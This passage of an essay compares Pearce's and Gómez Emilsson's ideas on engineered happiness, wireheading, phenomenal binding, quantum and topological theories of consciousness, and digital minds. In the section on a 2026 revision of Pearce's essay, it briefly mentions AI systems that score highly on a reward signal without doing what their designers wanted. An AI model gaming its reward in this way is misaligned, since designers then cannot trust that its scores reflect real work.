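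|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Low-level depression | Morning: energetic work, making others happy | Spiritual |
| Spiritual | Boredom, strange beliefs, sometimes distress | Afternoon: creativity and psychedelic-like states | Slow |
| Slow | Low-level anxiety | Night: deep relaxation | Fast |

If someone has a fixed probability *p* of staying in a state for another hour, the mean stay is 1/(1 − *p*) hours. When *p* is 0.99, that is 100 hours, or more than four days of hyper-motivation. When *p* is 0.875, it is 8 hours, and three such states fill a day on average. But about 12 per cent of those stays last longer than 16 hours, and one in eight ends after a single hour. For a dependable routine, the chance of leaving has to rise the longer a person stays. Each euphoria therefore has to weaken the longer it lasts, and removing tolerance altogether would spoil the design.

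Natural moods can change much more slowly. *Bluetooth-sensed social presence is associated with immediate vigor and delayed fatigue* sorted people's moods into two broad states and found that the vigorous one lasted 10.7 days on average and the fatigued one 6.2 days. These states are not euphorias, and people's moods surely varied within them, but the figures suggest how much faster Link and Leona's brains would have to switch.

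The cycle also gives them no information about their lives, because it changes their mood according to the hour, whatever has happened. If Leona's father died one morning, she would stay hyper-motivated until lunch. Under Pearce's gradients of bliss, her mood could drop but would stay above zero. Gómez Emilsson could use both, with events raising and lowering each euphoria within its part of the day, but he doesn't explain how they would fit together.

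Nobody can build any part of this design yet. Gómez Emilsson says the safeguards needed for fast euphoria have not been invented. He expects the genetic work to cost billions of dollars and to involve hundreds of thousands of researchers experimenting on themselves over the coming centuries.

### Seven traits and a market for experiences

Being happy is not enough if pure replicators can crowd happy people out. Gómez Emilsson therefore lists seven traits for people who have gained full control over their own pleasure and pain:

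1. They always feel good, or at least stay above hedonic zero.
2. Their picture of the physical and social world is accurate enough.
3. They can explore any known state of consciousness at will.
4. They can produce information that is useful to others.
5. They have no unconscious bonds and are protected against mind control.
6. They can get out of moods, thoughts and social situations that trap them.
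7. They can make others happier in ways those others did not know were possible.

He defends the first trait on ethical grounds, arguing that nobody should create a being that might not be glad to be alive. The others mostly concern making a living. He imagines groups of explorers who discover new states of consciousness and sell instructions for reaching them. He calls these groups "Super-Shulgin Academies", after the chemist Alexander Shulgin. People already spend enormous sums on becoming happier, and he thinks that if they buy what the explorers find, feeling wonderful becomes part of a competitive trade instead of distracting from one.

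According to Gómez Emilsson's summary of evolutionary game theory, a lasting strategy must do well against other strong strategies, do well against itself, and resist strategies designed to exploit it. Explorers do well among themselves because they share discoveries. To protect them from exploitation, he relies on their deep knowledge of consciousness and on admitting only benevolent researchers. But they do well against others only if people keep buying experiences, and pure replicators, who don't care how they feel, would buy none. Suppose each explorer earns 10 when everyone buys experiences, and proportionally less when fewer people do, while each replicator always earns 6. Explorers come out ahead as long as more than 60 per cent of people are buyers. Below that, they lose ground to replicators, which leaves fewer buyers and makes explorers lose even more. A market like this could therefore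 protect a society that already cares about experience, but could not rescue one that has mostly stopped caring. Gómez Emilsson warns that pure replicators win if demand falls too low, so he wants to build the market soon.

Demand might fall even without replicators. People who already feel wonderful may not pay much to feel slightly better, especially if Gómez Emilsson is right that differences between intense pleasures are harder to notice. He also hopes the academies will eventually put every known state in a free library, but explorers could then charge only for discoveries the library didn't yet have. An indifferent company could also sell bliss, as long as it had employees who could find it.

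### Would they be in touch with reality?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. Some of this reluctance may be a preference for the life people already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine, roughly half chose to stay.

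Unlike people in Nozick's tank, Link and Leona work, have friends and make real people happy. But someone who always feels good may not look hard for bad news. Leona could live for years with a husband who doesn't love her and never feel that anything was missing. Gómez Emilsson does not mention Nozick, but he warns against "a world of your own", in which people who can edit their feelings come to believe that everything is already perfect. His safeguard is the accurate picture of the world on his list, which he says people need to survive and work with others. That need gives them a reason to be right about whatever affects their income or safety, but it gives Leona little reason to find out about her husband. On Nozick's view, the truth about him matters even if she never loses money by not knowing it.

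*Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026), a revision of the 1999 essay, contains a more direct reply. It carries Pearce's name, but a transcript on HedWeb shows that the AI model Claude wrote it in response to a one-line request, so it is better evidence of what Pearce is willing to publish than of how he would argue. It addresses the objection that people with raised set-points are like AI systems that score highly on a reward signal without doing what their designers wanted. It replies that human feelings have no outside designer, so there is no gap between the signal and the real goal. This is unconvincing, because if a mother feels sure that her child is safe when the child is in danger, there is a gap between what she feels and what she wants, even though no designer is involved. The revision also points out that raising the set-point leaves relationships and achievements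 in place. That is a better answer, and it works for Link and Leona too, as long as they can still tell when a relationship has failed.

### Pearce's case against wireheading

Gómez Emilsson's references include ten entries under Pearce's name, and he cites the 1999 essay both times he introduces wireheading. The two men use the word very differently. On HedWeb, Pearce tries to separate lifelong happiness from two images that put people off it: the rat at its lever, and soma, the drug that keeps everyone docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" and would rather have genes that keep the set-point high from birth. Gómez Emilsson keeps the word despite its bad reputation and tries to make the best case for the idea. Since Link and Leona also owe their happiness to their genes, some of this disagreement is only about terminology.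 Pearce's choice is probably wiser for persuading the public, because "wireheading" will remind readers of the rat.

They differ more over evolution. Pearce predicts that once people stop ageing, society will have to limit births and will then choose children's genes deliberately. Genes for kindness would spread because people preferred them, and benevolence would be stable against "defectors". This depends on a regulator that nobody can evade. A group that secretly copied itself as fast as possible could outnumber the kind people, and Gómez Emilsson worries about such a group. He therefore adds to Pearce's high set-point a cycle that keeps happy people from getting stuck and a way for them to earn enough to survive among competitors who don't care about happiness.

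Drug tolerance is the obstacle in the 2016 essay that he now most wants to remove. He told Joy that solving it would do much more good than a new antidepressant or "the next aspirin", because people adapt to painkillers as well as to pleasures. He hopes ibogaine and flumazenil will reverse it, but ibogaine can cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, and flumazenil can trigger seizures in people who depend on sedatives. Eliminating tolerance completely would also bring back the danger of getting stuck. Link and Leona move on because each euphoria fades, but someone whose MDMA never lost its effect might see no reason to stop taking it. His design implies that the research should aim to remove the misery that follows a pleasure but still let the pleasure fade somewhat.

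## Unified experience and the physics of mind

When a woman watches a red ball roll across the floor, separate groups of neurons in her brain respond to its colour, shape and movement. But she sees one moving red ball, as part of a single experience that also includes the floor, the music next door and an ache in her knee. Philosophers call this unity phenomenal binding. Pearce and Gómez Emilsson both think that ordinary neuroscience can't explain it and that the explanation has to come from physics, but they disagree about which physics explains it.

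### Pearce's argument

As a physicalist, Pearce believes that the equations of physics leave nothing out. But they predict only how an electron will behave, not what it is apart from its behaviour. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism* (2014, updated 2016), Pearce conjectures that an electron is, in itself, experience. People know only their own minds from the inside, and those consist of experience, so perhaps everything else does too. If so, nobody has to explain how unfeeling matter comes to feel. A stone would contain only what William James called "mind-dust", tiny flickers of experience that belong to nobody, so Pearce doesn't think that stones have minds.

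Binding then becomes the main difficulty. If each neuron has its own speck of experience, a brain has 86 billion specks, and Pearce argues that sending signals between them would not merge them. If every American pricked a finger at the same moment, there would be hundreds of millions of small pains and no giant one. Vinding (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, an interview with Pearce, reduces the argument to four steps, which Pearce accepts:

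1. Experience is unified.
2. The mind is physical, with nothing added.
3. Some physical state must therefore be unified in the same way.
4. Only coherent quantum states have that kind of unity.

### Superposition and decoherence

A quantum system in a superposition is in a combination of states that would exclude each other in everyday life. An electron can pass through two slits at once, for example. Each route contributes a wave, and the two waves may be in or out of step when they reach the screen. If either route alone would give a brightness of 1 at some point, both together give

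brightness = 2 + 2 cos φ

where φ is how far out of step the waves are. The result varies from 4, where the waves reinforce each other, to 0, where they cancel. These stripes, called interference, show that both routes contributed. Collisions with air molecules disturb φ. Once φ varies at random, cos φ averages to zero and the brightness is 2 everywhere, as if each electron had taken only one route. This is decoherence. Strictly speaking, the superposition spreads into the surroundings and doesn't vanish.

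Two neurons, one that responds to red and one to roundness, could be in a superposition of "both firing" and "both resting". The pair would then have a definite state, but neither neuron would. Pearce wants a whole of this kind because it is more than a collection of parts. But the superposition includes "both resting" as much as "both firing", and he doesn't explain why it should feel like seeing a red ball.

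Brains are warm and wet, so decoherence in them is extremely fast. Pearce accepts that a superposition of neurons lasts a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or less. He concludes that a mind is a succession of such states, like the frames of a film, running at somewhere between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ frames a second. (The lowest rate would give each frame 100 femtoseconds, so his figures don't quite agree.)

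### The interferometry test

Pearce proposes growing a network of neurons in a dish, training it to recognise several objects, and recording which neurons fire together for each one. Experimenters would then look for interference from superpositions of those neurons.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No interference, or a departure from the standard quantum equations | Pearce is wrong. Physicists who think large superpositions collapse by themselves expect this. |
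| Interference unrelated to the object that the network recognises | Pearce is wrong, and the superpositions are noise. |
| Interference from all and only the neurons that fire together for that object | The result supports Pearce. |

Nobody appears to have run this test. Pearce wrote that it was beyond existing techniques, and told Vinding he wasn't especially optimistic about getting an answer soon. Experimenters usually send particles through gratings in a vacuum. In 2019 Fein and colleagues did this with molecules of up to about 2,000 atoms. A neuron has at least a hundred trillion atoms and has to stay warm and wet to work.

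Pearce considers the design decisive. The third result would be astonishing, but a materialist could accept that the brain uses superpositions to recognise objects and still deny that those superpositions are experiences.

### Tegmark, Chalmers and the functionalists

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, far too short for thought. Pearce accepts such calculations but treats the absurd conclusion as a prediction to test. He says the nature of each quantum state matters, not its duration.

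This reply leaves binding with little function. Pearce thinks binding evolved because it is useful, for example by letting an animal see a whole lion approaching and run away. But light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, much less than the width of a typical neuron's cell body, so one side of a brain-wide frame could not influence the other before the frame ended. Any useful processing would have to span many frames, but Pearce claims unity only within each one.

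Pearce also needs to explain why the superpositions would be orderly. He appeals to "quantum Darwinism", the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of how some quantum states survive contact with their surroundings, and admits that he can't work out the details for the brain. But the states that survive in Zurek's account look classical, such as a neuron definitely firing or definitely resting. The process removes superpositions of the two, so Zurek's theory seems to count against Pearce.

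David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of why brain activity feels like anything, objects that experience and the brain have different structures. A scan of someone looking at a cat shows scattered active cells and nothing shaped like the cat they see. Chalmers therefore takes seriously the dualist view that experience is something beyond the physical. Pearce replies that scanners are too slow and that a perfect match may exist at the scale of femtoseconds, but he hasn't said which quantum superposition would match which experience.

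Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think binding needs no special physics. They point out that a video game character looks nothing like the code that produces it, yet nobody concludes that computers need quantum effects to run games. Pearce answers that the unified character exists only in the player's mind, while the screen has separate pixels.

This deals with the video game but not with functionalism. A functionalist can say that the woman's brain has bound red and round if she can report, remember and reach for one red, round thing. Pearce would object that a machine could do all this without any unified experience, and he calls the methods that programmers use "workarounds". But if workarounds can produce the same abilities, it is harder to see why unified experience would have evolved.

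Gómez Emilsson instead replies that even an illusion of unity has to present several things together. This isn't conclusive, because a brain might represent a scene as unified even if nothing physical in the brain is unified, just as an atlas can show one united country on ten separate sheets. Introspection can't settle the matter, since someone with such a brain would describe her experience in the same words.

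### From binding to boundaries

In the Future of Life Institute's *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), both men treated each moment of experience as a real physical unit that does useful computing. Gómez Emilsson doubted that plants have such moments, because running a conscious model of the world takes a lot of energy. Pearce added that usefulness alone explains nothing, since telepathy would be useful too. He said he was "agnostic" about whether the world outside his mind consists of experience.

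Gómez Emilsson agrees with Pearce that some physical state must be as unified as experience is, but he looks for a different one. He compared it to a molecule, whose behaviour chemists can't predict one bond at a time. They have to consider all its electrons and nuclei together, although no new law of physics is involved. He then described twisting a balloon in the middle, which makes two chambers out of one skin. He calls the corresponding process in nature topological segmentation, after topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending. He applied the idea to the quantum wave function in 2020 and to the brain's electromagnetic field in 2023.

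Starting from fields turns the question round. If the world consists of separate particles, the puzzle is how many of them become one mind. If it consists of continuous fields, everything is already connected, and the puzzle is what separates one mind from the rest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!*, credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed statement of this boundary problem, in 1998. They divide it into five questions:

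- Why does experience have a sharp edge?
- Why are we not the smaller systems inside our brains?
- Why are we not larger systems, such as choirs or cities?
- Why can't one person's experience run into another's?
- How does a boundary persist from one moment to the next?

Pearce has trouble with the first. He says that decoherence is never complete, so the whole universe is one superposition and a mind must fade into it by degrees. In *costs of embodiment*, Gómez Emilsson argues that such fading is impossible. He reasons that if a sound belongs to the same experience as a sight, and the sight to the same experience as a thought, then all three belong to one experience, and nothing can belong to it only partly. Michael Lockwood, whose book inspired Pearce's theory, took seriously the possibility that such chains can break, in which case an experience may not need a sharp boundary.

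Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the edge is a closed structure in the field, which they call a pocket. While it lasts, it traps energy within a certain range of wavelengths. They suggest that the pocket behind ordinary human experience might be several centimetres across and last a few milliseconds. There may be billions of others, each with some rudimentary experience, but only the one that includes the activity of the brain's short-term memory feels like a continuing person. The pocket could also influence behaviour, because electric fields in the brain affect when neurons fire.

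One advantage of topology is that observers in relative motion agree about it, while they can disagree about which events are simultaneous. For two events a distance *L* apart, an observer moving at speed *v* disagrees about their relative timing by about *vL*/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. At walking pace, across ten centimetres of brain, that is roughly 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. This is negligible for theories that explain binding by neurons firing in step over milliseconds. But it is a hundred times longer than a frame of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, so someone walking past the woman would disagree with her about which of her neurons shared a frame.

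### Does topology explain unity?

It is doubtful that closed structures can mark a boundary. Gómez Emilsson told Joy that the boundary is a loop in which a particle would circle for ever. But a loop encloses an area only on a surface, and in three-dimensional space it encloses no volume. Magnetic field lines nearly always form loops, and light passes through them. He needs a closed surface that nothing relevant can cross. Fusion reactors use nested magnetic surfaces to confine hot gas, but nobody has shown that brains contain anything comparable.

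Even a perfect boundary would not explain why the contents form one experience. A sealed box can hold many separate marbles. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy respond that fields are "unified by default", but concede that their solution works only if field theories have already solved the binding problem. A field is in a sense one thing, but each point in it still responds only to its immediate neighbours.

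Gómez Emilsson has since conceded this point. In *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, a 2026 essay written with heavy help from an AI model, he says that the boundary alone does not make the inside a whole. He now describes the pocket as a four-dimensional object, extended in time as well as space, that lasts some tens of milliseconds. Signals can cross it in that time, but they could not cross one of Pearce's frames. He disagrees with Pearce's femtosecond timescale because experience doesn't seem to come in such short pieces.

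The longer duration makes it easier to see how a moment of experience could be useful. It doesn't explain unity, because signals also cross a computer chip in far less time, and he doesn't think this unifies anything. He foresees the objection that his pocket is just a stack of shorter experiences and replies that the slices aren't real parts of it, but he is then asserting that the whole comes first without arguing for it. So far, topology offers a possible boundary for experience but doesn't explain the unity within it, which he still assumes.

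The theory is testable in principle. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest mapping the brain's fields, finding closed structures and disrupting them with electromagnetic pulses. If they are right, destroying the main pocket should interrupt experience altogether, not just change what the person sees. In the 2026 essay, Gómez Emilsson admits that no such evidence is "in hand". He was more confident in Qualia Computing's *The View From My Topological Pocket* (2023), where he wrote that any errors in his reasoning probably wouldn't change the overall solution.

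He told Joy that quantum boundaries are "too extremely small" to enclose a human experience. That is a fair objection to treating single atoms as minds, but Pearce's superpositions would span the brain. Their problem is how briefly they last. Topology, like qualia research in general, doesn't require Pearce's metaphysics. Mitchell Porter, who once worked for the quantum-mind theorist Stuart Hameroff, recalls that he was a dualist when he held his first theory, which tied consciousness to knots of electromagnetic or gravitational flux.

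### Digital minds

Pearce thinks that no ordinary digital computer has a mind, however intelligent its behaviour. In his 2021 interview with Vinding, he argues that even if every 1 and 0 in a computer were a speck of experience, nobody would experience the specks together, because the program works only if the bits stay separate. He thinks that a quantum computer might have unified experience, though he doubts that it would feel pleasure or pain, and that networks of living neurons in a laboratory could suffer. He grants that digital minds are possible if abstract programs can somehow create experience, but he thinks this would contradict physicalism.

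Gómez Emilsson agrees that today's computers are not conscious. *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2022) holds that they will stay unconscious until they compute with physical fields that have clear topological boundaries. Engineers could therefore build a conscious machine, but not by writing better software. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 paper, which attributes some experience to every closed pocket, because chips also produce electromagnetic fields and might contain such pockets. He could reply that any experiences in them would be brief, isolated and unconnected to what the program is doing.

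He was still working on the question in November 2025. *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* (Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, used field theories as its worked example. His 2026 essay returns to an argument against functionalism that he and Percy published in 2022. In it, a computer made of water pipes runs a program that functionalists consider conscious. Someone then slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and valve, leaving two identical computers running side by side. If there are now two minds, the sheet has doubled the amount of experience without adding any water. If there is only one, functionalists have to explain how two separate machines share it.

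They can accept the doubling, which is strange but not contradictory. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, and that there can be amounts in between.

Functionalists also have a positive argument from Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. She still says that she sees one red ball. It is hard to believe that her unified experience could disappear without her noticing, so it probably survives. Pearce and Gómez Emilsson can reply that no digital chip would respond exactly like a neuron, because superpositions or fields affect what neurons do. But then a brain of chips that ignored these effects should eventually behave differently. If it didn't, they would have to give up either their view of digital minds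 or their claim that binding is useful.

Gómez Emilsson is fairly relaxed about the disagreement. He told Joy that people who think of experiences as algorithms could still make useful discoveries, though he would bet that an approach based on physics would lead to them faster.

### One subject, many subjects

If each moment of experience is a separate physical thing, it is unclear what makes a woman who wakes up the same subject who went to bed the night before. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Gómez Emilsson distinguished three answers. Closed individualism is the common-sense view that one subject lasts from birth to death. Empty individualism holds that each moment is a different subject, and open individualism holds that all experiences belong to a single subject. He thinks either empty or open individualism is probably true. The feeling of continuity doesn't help to decide which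 view is right, because a subject that existed for only a moment but had the woman's memories would feel the same continuity.

The physics that both men propose seems to favour empty individualism. At 10¹⁵ frames a second, Pearce's theory implies more than 10²⁴ subjects in a life of eighty years. Gómez Emilsson's pockets are longer and fewer, but in the 2026 essay he says neighbouring ones overlap in time. If they share part of the field, that part belongs to two subjects at once, which is awkward for a theory meant to give every experience a sharp boundary.

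Pearce said that life would be unlivable without the fiction of a lasting self, but he also thinks the fiction does harm. For example, he considers it scapegoating to execute a man for a murder he committed twenty years ago. Gómez Emilsson once believed that the best thing he could do for the world was to write in favour of open individualism, the belief that each of us is everyone. People who believe this have a reason to cooperate, though he warned that selfish people could pretend to believe it. It can also be a horrible thing to believe, because it implies that we are the pigs in factory farms.

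He suggested that empty individualism supports negative utilitarianism, since a moment of agony is then the whole of some subject's existence, though a moment of joy would equally be the whole of another's. Empty individualism instead undermines the idea that later benefits can compensate for suffering. If a woman has a painful tooth pulled so that she can eat comfortably for years, one set of subjects suffers and a different set benefits. Open individualism has the opposite problem, because the same subject suffers and benefits in every sacrifice, including the torment of one child for the joy of a city, which Pearce refuses to accept. Gómez Emilsson said that a single universal subject might accept some terrible suffering for much greater happiness later, but admitted that this sounds "completely insane" to anyone in the middle of a cluster headache.
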